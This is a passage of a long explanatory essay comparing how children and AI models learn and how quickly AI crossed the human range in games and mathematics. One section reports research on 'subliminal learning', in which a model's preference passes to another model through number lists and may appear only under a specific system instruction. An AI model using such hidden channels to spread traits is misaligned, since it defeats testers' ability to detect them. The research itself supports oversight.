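The two learners don't end up knowing the same things. A 13-year-old speaks one or two languages, while a model trained on 15 trillion tokens has also taken in case law, organic chemistry and a large share of the world's public software. A fairer comparison gives a model no more words than a child gets. The BabyLM competition has done this since 2023, and *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at 100 million words, with about ten passes over them. Even with this repetition, which children don't get, such models rarely show any in-context learning. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Michael Frank, the Stanford psychologist behind the estimates above, as saying that toddlers produce sentences after 10 to 30 million words, but that GPT-2, an early language model,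 trained on 30 million words is "a nonsense generator".

So there is a real gap, even if it is smaller than a factor of 150,000. The data children get from their senses, beyond language, might account for it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The sample efficiency black hole*, estimates that everything a person sees, hears and feels by adulthood might amount to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If the figure is 100 billion, Llama 3 had only 150 times as much data as a person. But people who are born blind or deaf miss much of this data and are just as intelligent. Turing made a similar point with Helen Keller, who was educated without sight or hearing. In BabyLM, no entry that added images to the text beat the organisers' baseline models.

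The senses probably help with learning what particular words refer to. In an experiment reported by Scientific American, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a network on recordings from a camera worn by one baby, and it learned to match some everyday words with pictures. This shows that such words can be learned from a child's own experience without much built in, but not that children learn them the same way.

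Another reply is that evolution did the pretraining. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and most of it has nothing to do with the brain. *AI Learning Efficiency* points out that even a small version of Llama, with 8 billion weights, takes up about 12 gigabytes. The genome therefore can't contain anything like a trained model. Patel thinks evolution found good settings for learning and good objectives to learn from. These need not take up much space, since the program that trains a language model is also tiny compared with the model. Frank adds that infants may start with some basic knowledge of objects and agents, which could speed up their later learning.

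Children's efficiency seems to come from how they learn rather than from better data provided by their parents. In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) trained small models on speech addressed to children and on other kinds of text, and found that the speech had no special advantage. This fits the evolutionary explanation, but it also means that researchers might find an equally good learning method without copying the brain.

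All of these comparisons are rough. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses them only as illustrations, partly because models learn mostly from writing. Writing is about 5,000 years old, and children have to be taught it, whereas they pick up speech without lessons.

### Children speed up

A child's learning also changes over time in a way that a model's does not. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say between the ages of 8 and 36 months. He pictures each word as a bucket. Every time the child hears the word, a drop falls in, and when the bucket is full the child has learned it. If the drops stay the same size, the odds that a child can say a word rise in proportion to age. Frank's model allows them to rise faster:

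odds of saying the word ∝ (age)^κ

If κ is 1, a word heard at age three counts as much as a word heard at age one. In the five groups of children, κ was between 10.6 and 13.3. If a child has a 10% chance of saying a certain word at 20 months, the chance at 24 months is 12% when κ is 1 and 43% when κ is 10.6.

Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as many as a three-year-old has heard, and converted their progress on each word to the same scale. The models' κ was close to 1. The children's figures come from parents, who notice only the words a child says, so a child who merely becomes more talkative will look like a faster learner. This effect is very unlikely to explain the whole difference between the children and the models.

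Frank suggests two kinds of reason why older toddlers learn words faster. Their brains have matured, so they remember more and recognise words faster. They also use what they know to learn more. A child who knows "dog" and "chased" can guess something about "ibex" from "the dog chased the ibex". Networks don't mature, but nothing prevents a machine from using old knowledge to learn faster, and large language models do this when they learn a new word from a definition in their input. Frank's models may have been too small, or trained on too little text, to acquire this ability.

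### What changes inside each learner

When a person learns something lasting, connections between neurons change. *Limits to Learning*, an essay on a discussion forum, compares this to training, which changes a network's weights. It compares a person's use of new information, before any lasting change, to in-context learning. The comparison is useful, but people constantly turn new information into lasting memories. A nurse who hears about a new drug in the morning can use the information at once and will probably remember some of it the next week. A model can also use the information at once, but it retains none of it after the input is cleared.

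People and networks also forget differently. A person who studies Spanish may get worse at French, but won't lose the ability to add. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other numbers and then trained it to add two. It soon lost the ability to add one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights store many things, and training on new material changes those weights to fit the new material. Developers can limit the damage by mixing old examples in with the new ones or by changing only a few weights, and large networks forget less than small ones. But forgetting still makes it harder for a model than for a person to learn one thing at a time.

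### Must a general intelligence learn quickly?

Some critics conclude from the data gap that current methods can't lead to AGI. A common example is Google DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. It began by imitating a large collection of human games and then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against versions of itself. A human professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have 23 years of play, and would still have learned more than 2,500 times faster. With a more realistic 10,000 hours of practice, the ratio is about 50,000. The critics argue that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly, that AlphaStar and language models learn slowly, and that no amount of slow learning will produce that ability.

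The example is weak evidence about what machines can do, because DeepMind had little reason to save data. A simulated game costs almost nothing, so the easiest way to improve a program is to let it play more. Similarly, Frank noted in 2023 that language model developers had not made sample efficiency a priority, because adding more data worked.

Game-playing networks are also small, often a hundredth of the size of a language model, and larger networks need less data. Patel tested how far this could go. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he estimates that a leading model has about 5 trillion weights. In 2022 DeepMind researchers fitted the loss of language models with a formula:

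loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When developers divide their computing power between size and data in the best way, the term with N is about 0.82 times the term with D. An infinitely large network would have no N term, so the D term could grow by a factor of 1.82 with the same loss. The amount of data could then shrink by a factor of

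1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten. The formula describes one way of training one family of networks, so a different method might do better, but size alone doesn't come close to explaining the gap.

AlphaGo Zero is a better counterexample, because it learned slowly and still surpassed everyone. Its network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search used these suggestions to look ahead. The search usually found better moves, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner, which improved the next round of searches. The program played about 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Someone playing ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000. That count leaves out what a person learns from earlier players' experience. MIRI doubts that even the most talented person could work out Go alone and then beat a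 professional of the lowest rank.

*Limits to Learning* correctly objects that self-play can't supply unlimited data for most of what people do. But one clear exception is enough to refute the critics' claim that slow learning can't produce very high ability.

They also confuse the speed of training with the speed at which the trained system learns. Evolution is extremely slow but produced people, who learn quickly, and pretraining is slow but produces models that can learn from a few examples in their input. In a paper quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius and colleagues predicted that a language model would almost certainly fail at any game it hadn't seen before. On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, however, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on nearly every level. Those games are small, and a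 long open-ended one would be a harder test. Still, a system that needs trillions of tokens to train can then learn the rules of a new game faster than most people.

In late 2025, people who thought slow learners couldn't be general could still point out that no language model had contributed a correct new idea to any science. A year later, despite whatever their training lacked, models had helped mathematicians prove the Riemann hypothesis and solve hundreds of other open problems.

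The argument works better for skills with little training data. For example, hardly any recordings of psychotherapy sessions exist, because patients have a right to privacy. Patel notes that even a fully pretrained model may need examples from hundreds of experts to learn one more office skill, and hundreds or thousands of attempts at each practice problem that a student would do once or twice. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even counting everything a 16-year-old has already learned about moving through the world, Patel thinks the teenager needs at least a thousand times less data than self-driving cars have needed.

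He also explains why companies may not care that models learn slowly. A person who had to read every public program on the internet to become a competent programmer would never earn back the cost of the education. Training a model this way can still pay off, because its developers train it once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. Whether slow learning holds AI back in a given job therefore depends on how much the work changes from day to day.

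### Learning shared between copies

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks machines have an advantage in learning that no human group can match. He compares a set of identical networks to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it.

The method is simple. A developer loads the same weights onto many machines and gives each machine a different part of the data. Each one calculates how its own part would change every weight, and the training program applies the average of these changes to all the copies:

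new weight = old weight − step size × average of the copies' gradients

When copies of a neural network average their weights, every copy benefits from text that only one of them processed. People can't average their brains, because no two brains have the same connections, and a change that stores a French verb in one would have an unpredictable effect in another. They have to put what they know into words. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about a hundred bits, while copies of a large network can exchange trillions of bits at a time.

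Training already works this way, which is one reason developers can get through 33 trillion tokens in months. This makes learning faster but not more efficient, since each copy still learns no more from a page than it would alone. Hinton's description fits training better than everyday use, because copies talking to customers don't normally change their weights, so there are no changes to average.

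Related models can also pass on traits without anyone intending it, and in a way that people do not, through lists of numbers. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers, then trained a "student", which started as a copy of the same model, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models. This fits an explanation based on shared weights, in which the preference slightly alters which numbers the teacher produces, and a student with the same weights can most easily imitate those numbers by shifting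 towards the preference as well.

Later work found the effect fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists of numbers and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. They mostly used LoRA, a method that saves computation by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of additional ones. Before training, the model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving model, with Qwen's standard opening instruction in both training and testing, this rose to 50.4% at best. It reached 97.9% when the instruction in both stages called the model ChatGPT. But when they trained with the ChatGPT instruction and tested with the Qwen instruction, the figure was never above 1%. Preferences for dolphins didn't transfer at all, and neither did any preference when the researchers trained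 all the weights or used Llama 3.1.

These results show that subliminal learning is an unreliable way for traits to spread, at least in small open models. They don't settle what happened in the original experiments with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose the details of the training it offers customers. A preference that appears only after a certain instruction could be worse for safety than an obvious one, because a tester who used a different instruction would miss it.

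### Facts that a model has read but can't use

People also make the opposite mistake and expect a model to have learned more than it has. Someone who reads that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer can usually also say who Pfeiffer's son is. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. They also trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who had composed the piece, the models gave his name no more often than a random one. Berglund and colleagues called this the reversal curse.

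It follows from how pretraining works. Training on a sentence that begins with Cruise makes his mother's name more probable after his, but does little to make his name more probable after hers. People have a mild form of the same problem, and find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards. But a person who reads a sentence about a mother and son also remembers the relationship between them, and can use it to recall either one from the other.

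The reversal curse never applied to facts in a model's input. GPT-4 could read the sentence about Cruise and answer questions in both directions. In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that models often generalise better from information in their input than from training on it. They narrowed the gap by having a model write out the implications of the facts and adding these to the training data. Other researchers have trained models on text both forwards and backwards.

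Newer models can also work around the problem when they answer. A model that writes out its reasoning can list actors who might fit and recall each one's mother until it finds a match. A model with web access can look up the name. The question about Cruise is no longer a useful test because it is widely discussed online. Models trained in the ordinary way probably still have the weakness for obscure facts that appeared in training only once and in one order. So when a model fails to mention a relevant fact, a user can't tell whether the fact was missing from its training data or was there but couldn't be retrieved from that direction.

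### Learning after release

AlphaStar illustrates why it matters whether a system keeps learning. StarCraft players constantly invent new strategies, but AlphaStar's weights no longer changed. Its results in the top league eventually stopped improving. Some strong players suspected that this was because the league was small, so its members met the program repeatedly and learned its habits. A program like this has its best chance in a short match against someone who has never faced it, because a person who plays it a hundred times in a month has time to adapt.

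Language models in late 2026 are in a similar position, though they can adapt much more within a session. Their weights still don't normally change with use. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* describes a March 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik. They point out that when conditions change, engineers have to collect new data and retrain the model, whereas a toddler switches freely between watching, trying things and deciding what deserves attention. They want AI to combine learning from observation, which scales well but can't distinguish causes from coincidences, with learning from action, which can discover new solutions but needs a huge number of attempts. A third component would decide when to use each. The design is based on what people and animals do, and it hasn't yet been shown to help in a working system.

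For now, developers rely on substitutes. They give models notes and records of earlier work, which made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. They also release new models often. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra by November. A new release can include what developers learned from users of the last one, so the series adapts even though each model doesn't.

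Having machines learn on the job as people do would also have drawbacks. If each copy learned separately from its own users, the copies would grow less alike, and their changes would become harder to average. A company would also have to test thousands of different models instead of one. It might prefer to collect lessons from all the copies, check them, and train them into a single update every night or week. An individual copy would then learn more slowly than a new employee does, but each lesson would reach all the copies.

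## Growth in ability and the human range

A new employee usually improves quickly in the first year and slowly after the tenth. Mental ability follows a similar curve over a lifetime. Children reason better every year, most people think fastest in their twenties, and after that they keep gaining knowledge while slowly losing speed. Someone reasoning from this curve may expect an AI to improve until it is about as capable as a clever adult and then level off.

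### Why people level off

A child's brain reaches about 90% of its adult volume by the age of six. It continues to mature for about another twenty years, as the long fibres between regions gain insulation and little-used connections disappear, mostly on an inherited timetable.

More growth would have had drawbacks for our ancestors. A larger head makes birth more dangerous. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, which was a lot for people who often went hungry. A longer childhood would have left fewer years for raising children. Adults can keep learning, but they have limited time for it, and eventually they age.

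None of these causes applies to a machine. Developers can build a larger network if they can pay for the chips and electricity, and a network's weights don't age.

The limited supply of text could slow the growth of machine ability. In the formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to language models in 2022, halving the part of the loss that depends on data takes about twelve times as much text. But no term in the formula corresponds to human ability, so this slowdown could come well below the human level or well above it. Imitation is a better reason to expect machine ability to level off near the human level, since a program that only copies human players is unlikely to play better than they do.

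Chess provides the longest record of machines passing the human level. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference d between two ratings predicts what share of the points the stronger player will win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a program at about 800, a beginner's rating, in 1957. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, passing Garry Kasparov's human record of 2851. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558. Programs therefore gained an average of 43 points a year until they passed the best human level and 47 points a year afterward. Magnus Carlsen, at his peak rating of 2882, could expect to score about 2% against the best program of 2020.

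The two rates aren't exactly comparable, because the later ratings come mostly from games between programs, and AI Impacts couldn't trace the source of the 1957 rating. Still, if chess programs had levelled off at the human level, we would see it in these figures.

### The village idiot and Einstein

In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky argued that the range of intelligence from the village idiot to Einstein looks wide only because people deal with no one but each other. He drew a longer line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, the last two almost touching, and a lot of empty space to the right. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, with perhaps a few small genetic differences in tuning. A chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart, and Yudkowsky suspected that our descendants might not see much difference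 either.

When Yudkowsky showed the chart at a conference in 2006, Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right.

People have used the chart to support two claims, one about how far intelligence can exceed the human level and the other about how quickly AI will pass from the village idiot to Einstein. The essay is mostly about the first. Yudkowsky points out that a person needs full concentration, with trillions of neural connections at work, to multiply two three-digit numbers. He thinks people evolved to hunt deer and then argue over who deserved the most meat, so Einstein's brain was badly suited to physics. It would be surprising if nothing could do physics much better than Einstein did.

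Scott Alexander makes the claim about speed more plainly in his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). If AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, he wrote, it might reach that of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day. The claim needs the extra assumption that little engineering work separates two minds with similar designs. Abilities far beyond any person's could be possible even if AI took fifty years to get from the village idiot to Einstein.

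### How long machines took to cross the human range

The human range on a task is the span of performance from a beginner to the best person alive. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked up how long machines took to cross this range in several fields.

The dates when AI enters and leaves the human range are often uncertain. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) relied on informed guesses for the early programs, which had no ratings because they didn't play in tournaments. For the end date, she started from May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. A newer version won 89 of 100 games against the May version, so it should have been at least Ke's equal even if the May version would have won only slightly more than 11% of a long series against him. This makes 2017 a reasonable end date.

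*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) dates the crossing by when programs began to beat players of different strengths. The StarCraft figure, from an AI Impacts summary (2020), covers the range up to a high professional level.

| Task | Lower end | Upper end | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| Draughts | between 1956 and 1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 years |
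| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | beginner | high professional | about 20 years |
| Classifying images | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

Image classification is the exception. In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at what each picture shows. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried the task, and their median error rate was 19%. A network beat that in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%. The best trained person on record had an error rate of 5.1%, and a network reached 4.5% in 2015.

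An untrained person attempting ImageNet has a lifetime's practice at seeing and mainly needs to learn the categories, which include over a hundred breeds of dog, whereas a beginner at chess has barely learned the rules. So the three years cover only the top part of the human range in vision. The upper end of that range is also uncertain because it is based on one careful volunteer, and nobody trains for ImageNet the way people train for chess.

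The crossing time also depends on the chosen starting point. In Slate Star Codex, Alexander recalls an earlier essay in which he used Go as evidence for a fast crossing. In September 2015 no program had ever beaten a professional in a fair game, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one. But those months covered only the last part of an improvement that had begun before 1987. AlphaGo Zero, however, went from random play to far beyond any person in three days. Researchers had needed decades to find the method, which then took three days to run. The chart's prediction of a fast crossing would fit an AI whose developers already had the right method before it reached the bottom of the human range. It fits much less well if they have to discover new methods as the AI crosses that range.

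Most of these tasks are games, and a reader of Slate Star Codex suggested another bias. People hold contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance, so there are none for filling out spreadsheets. Computers crossed the human range in arithmetic so quickly that people rarely think to include it. Leaving out such cases makes the typical crossing look slower than it is.

### Why people differ so much

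Chess programs took half a century to progress from the level of bad human players to that of good ones, which seems odd if human brains are so alike. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that people would differ greatly in intelligence however hard or easy it was to improve a mind, because every generation acquires new harmful mutations and natural selection takes time to remove them.

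A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose each child is born with one new mutation that slightly harms the brain, and each such mutation reduces the number of children its carrier has by 1%. The mutations build up until selection removes them as fast as they arrive, which happens when

average number carried = 1 / 0.01 = 100

Chance then gives most people between 80 and 120. Someone with 80 may think noticeably better than someone with 120, but an engineer can't learn from that difference how to improve on a brain that has none. Breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would make it better. AI Impacts gives an extreme example: a brain-dead person's brain has much the same structure as a healthy one, yet nobody would conclude that AI could easily go from the level of a dead person to that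 of a living one.

The argument is equally strong against inferring a short crossing from the similarity of human brains and inferring a long one from the size of the differences between people. Those differences can be very large. In one year's Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing while someone scored 100. AI Impacts also cites a 1957 study in which the most productive scientists in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. But these gaps may reflect training or persistence as much as general ability, and they are a poor measure of the engineering work needed to take an AI from one person's level to another's.

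Scott Alexander objects on Slate Star Codex that mutations explain why people differ from one another, but not why those differences are so large compared with the gap between a mouse and an average person. He suggests that brains may be built for purposes quite unlike chess. He imagines a child whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she has to build one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages only a couple of operations a second. In the same way, a poor chess player may be using a tiny fraction of a powerful brain, and a grandmaster a much larger fraction. If so, a chess program that beats the poor player is still far from matching a human brain at what the brain does best.

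This explains chess and mental arithmetic well, but Alexander notes that it also implies a narrow human range in driving. Steering among moving objects is close to what animal brains evolved to do, so even poor drivers should be using most of that capacity. Yet by 2017 self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best. (Driverless taxis have since become a commercial service in several American cities.) He therefore also considers the possibility that Hofstadter was right and the human range is enormous. One rough measure of brain size relative to body size gives 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (a factor of five, against three), but the step from chimpanzee to person is larger as a difference (5 points, against 2). Nobody knows which comparison to use, so the measure can't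 settle whether Hofstadter was right.

### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025 an X user wrote that the main lesson of the past few years was that the chart's tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, at least partly out of "youthful idealism". He added that AI had still crossed it in about five years, less than 7% of the field's 75-year history, and had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024. He also recalled winning a bet on the subject, probably his disagreement with the AI researcher Paul Christiano over whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano had put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more.

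Some readers were puzzled because they had always taken the chart to be about how far intelligence could rise above the human level, and nothing that had happened by 2025 was evidence against that. Yudkowsky explained that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein".

Others thought he was conceding too little. In his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had expected a sudden local rise in AI ability over weeks or hours, which he explicitly contrasted with years or decades. He based part of that expectation on AI improving itself, which is a separate argument. But people who had worked with him remembered him expecting AI to go from almost useless at intellectual work to stronger than humanity within months at most.

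Yudkowsky's critics and defenders offered several explanations for the slower crossing of the human range. One is based on how language models learn. Pretraining gets a network to roughly human ability in a few months, because the internet supplies a huge number of examples of ordinary human writing to imitate. After that, progress depends on examples of outstanding work, which are rare, or on new training methods, which researchers have to invent. On this account, the village idiot and Einstein may be as close in ability as Yudkowsky thought, but language models slow down between them because they learned by imitating ordinary writing. One objection is that measured progress hasn't slowed. METR's time horizons, for example, kept growing at least as fast after developers stopped relying mainly on larger pretraining runs.

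Another explanation is that knowledge can substitute for intelligence. A model that has read nearly everything, including countless worked solutions, can compete with people even if it learns new things more slowly. If extra knowledge improves performance less than extra intelligence does, a system that advances mainly by gaining knowledge will take longer to cross the human range. The evidence is that models need more examples than people do to learn the same thing. Critics replied that much of what we call intelligence may be knowledge of how to solve problems, in which case intelligence is not a separate quantity that models could lack.

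Some defenders of the chart denied that AI had begun to cross the human range. They argued that language models lack something essential to general intelligence, and that a true AGI would still go from the village idiot to Einstein very quickly. This could be correct, but accepting it would mean setting aside the evidence of the past few years with nothing to replace it. Without a test for what counts as a true AGI, no crossing, however slow, could count against this view. Everyone in the debate also faces the difficulty that a model can be below the village idiot at one task and above Einstein at another, so there may be no single date at which it enters or leaves the human range.

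### Mathematics from 2024 to 2026

That last difficulty is smaller within a single field such as mathematics, which has a fairly clear human scale. The scale runs from school problems, through the olympiad, a competition for the world's best school pupils, to problems that professional mathematicians have failed to solve.

Google DeepMind achieved a silver-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, according to a timeline by Lean FRO, the organisation that develops the Lean proof assistant. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 points out of 42 on that year's problems, enough for gold, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. OpenAI had developed it as a general reasoning model, and it worked in plain language without tools. Prediction markets had put the chance of an AI winning gold before the end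 of 2025 at less than 20%.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He believed the number could grow only very slightly faster than n, as it does when the points form a suitable square grid. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The proof uses algebraic number theory, which few people had connected with this kind of geometry.

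OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, presents ten more results on long-standing problems, found using about $2,000 of tokens in total. One disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns whether certain groups can be reconstructed from algebras built out of them. AI first solved a Millennium Prize Problem on 8 September, with a proof described in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). It proves that the equations for fluid motion can break down in a finite time even when the flow starts out smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that they needed 88 hours.

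OpenAI released solutions to 372 more problems on 6 October. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) cites a ranking that places 90 of them among the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. They included the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis but still went far beyond anything people had proved.

Progress on the full Riemann Hypothesis was just as abrupt. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve it when asked, but had improved a known bound. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge and Claude had a proof by late on 15 November and released it five days later. Alpöge steered the work towards the right comparison with a simpler case, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

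If AI was at the village idiot's level with GPT-4o in May 2024, it took 30 months to get from there to proving the most famous open problem in mathematics. Measured from the preview of o1 in September 2024 to the Erdős result, crossing the human range took 20 months. But these starting points are too late for mathematics, because ChatGPT 3.5 had already beaten the average adult on school questions in August 2023. In 2021, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 could solve only about a third of new primary-school word problems, even after extra training on such problems. Counting from then, the crossing took about five years.

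By any of these counts, Yudkowsky was right to withdraw his original timescale, because even 20 months is far longer than weeks or hours. Anyone who replaced it with AI Impacts' figures for chess and Go would have been much further off. The upper part of the scale does look as narrow as he drew it. An AI went from an olympiad gold medal to the Erdős result in ten months, and from there to the Riemann hypothesis in exactly six. Most people who win olympiad medals never become leading mathematicians, and those who do usually need ten years or more.

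Most forecasters expected AI to need many more years to prove the Riemann hypothesis. About five weeks before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that the problem needed something beyond current AI and might be solved around 2050. Understanding AI reports that experienced forecasters gave only a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. According to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the forecast for Riemann on the forecasting site Metaculus was the 2040s in July and 2035 a week before the proof. Many of these forecasters had reasonable grounds for caution, since no one had solved the problem in 167 years. But once AI was solving other famous problems every month, a problem's difficulty for people seems to have been a poor guide to how much longer AI would need.

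Mathematics also bears on the rival explanations for the slow crossing. If imitation holds language models near the human level, they should pull ahead of humans wherever developers can train them on something other than human examples. They did so in mathematics, where programs can score the model's own attempts. The evidence on knowledge is mixed. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that the quasi-Riemann proof used many things that people had toyed with but never put together, as one would expect from a system with enormous knowledge. His first impression was that the proof of the full hypothesis worked quite differently.

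### Why mathematics may be a special case

OpenAI calls mathematics a particularly clear testbed because its problems are precise and anyone competent can check a proposed proof. These features also make mathematics unusually well suited to reinforcement learning.

Checking also lets developers keep the successes and discard the failures. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI gave its agents about 4,000 problems to get the 372 solutions, a success rate of about 9%, and hasn't published a list of the failures. That rate is remarkable for problems that had defeated experts for decades, but it is useful only because checking separates the good answers from the bad. In surgery, by contrast, failed attempts can't be discarded. OpenAI later withdrew three of the October manuscripts, all from a group without Lean proofs.

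Proving theorems is also only part of a mathematician's work. After the Navier–Stokes result, twenty-eight winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that AI companies might close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. Alpöge admitted to publishing a complete argument before he had mastered the surrounding mathematics, and his work with AI ran to more than 250,000 pages. A leading human mathematician can usually explain a new proof to colleagues and say where it should lead. AI has passed the best people at finding proofs, but the milestones of 2026 don't measure those other abilities.

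There is some reason to expect the progress to spread beyond mathematics. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture had no special training for mathematics, and OpenAI argues that keeping a long argument coherent and connecting distant subjects will also help in biology, physics and engineering. Yudkowsky, in a comment that thezvi quotes, expects the methods to make AI very good at anything with a definite test. Many tasks have one, including much of the work of improving AI. But in biology the test may be an experiment that takes months, so a model gets far fewer scored attempts. To forecast how fast AI will cross the human range in another field, it therefore helps to know how quickly, cheaply and reliably people can judge attempts in that field.

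### Forecasts from the size of the brain

Some forecasters have tried to date the arrival of human-level AI by comparing computers with the brain. Hans Moravec, the roboticist who compared computer progress to a rising flood, made the best-known early attempts. In 1997 he started from the retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye, whose work he could compare with that of computer vision programs. He credited it with detecting edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second, and a program needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

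1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second

The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 100 trillion (10^14) instructions a second. Moravec expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he had estimated about 10 trillion and expected a supercomputer to match the brain by 2010.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, produced a much more elaborate version in 2020. She forecast "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She mainly estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using several biological comparisons, or anchors. The smallest was the computation in a human upbringing. At 10^15 operations a second, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first billion seconds,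 or 32 years. The largest was the computation done by all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41 operations. She gave most of the weight to other anchors, which combined the size of the brain with estimates of how much data a network of that size would need. She then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and budgets would grow. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

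Yudkowsky criticized the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He pointed out that nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with the 20 watts a brain uses, because brains and computers use energy too differently. He argued that the same holds for computation, since the amount a machine needs depends on its algorithms, and a better understanding of intelligence would reduce it. This version of the causal check raises a real problem for the anchors, because the brain's computing power comes from what neurons can do, and a different design need not require the same amount.

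Moravec's forecast for 2010 failed. Supercomputers passed 10 trillion operations a second by 2002, but nothing close to human intelligence ran on them in that decade. His later forecast was much more accurate. A graphics card released in 2022 for about $1,600 could perform some 80 trillion operations a second, and AI became broadly capable in the same decade. But Moravec's estimates covered only the computation needed to run a mind. Training a leading language model takes thousands of such chips working for months.

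Cotra's median now looks too late, although AI hasn't yet transformed the economy in the way she defined. Oddly, the anchor to which she gave the least weight, only 5%, has come closest. A standard estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is six operations per weight per token. For the largest version of Llama 3, with 405 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

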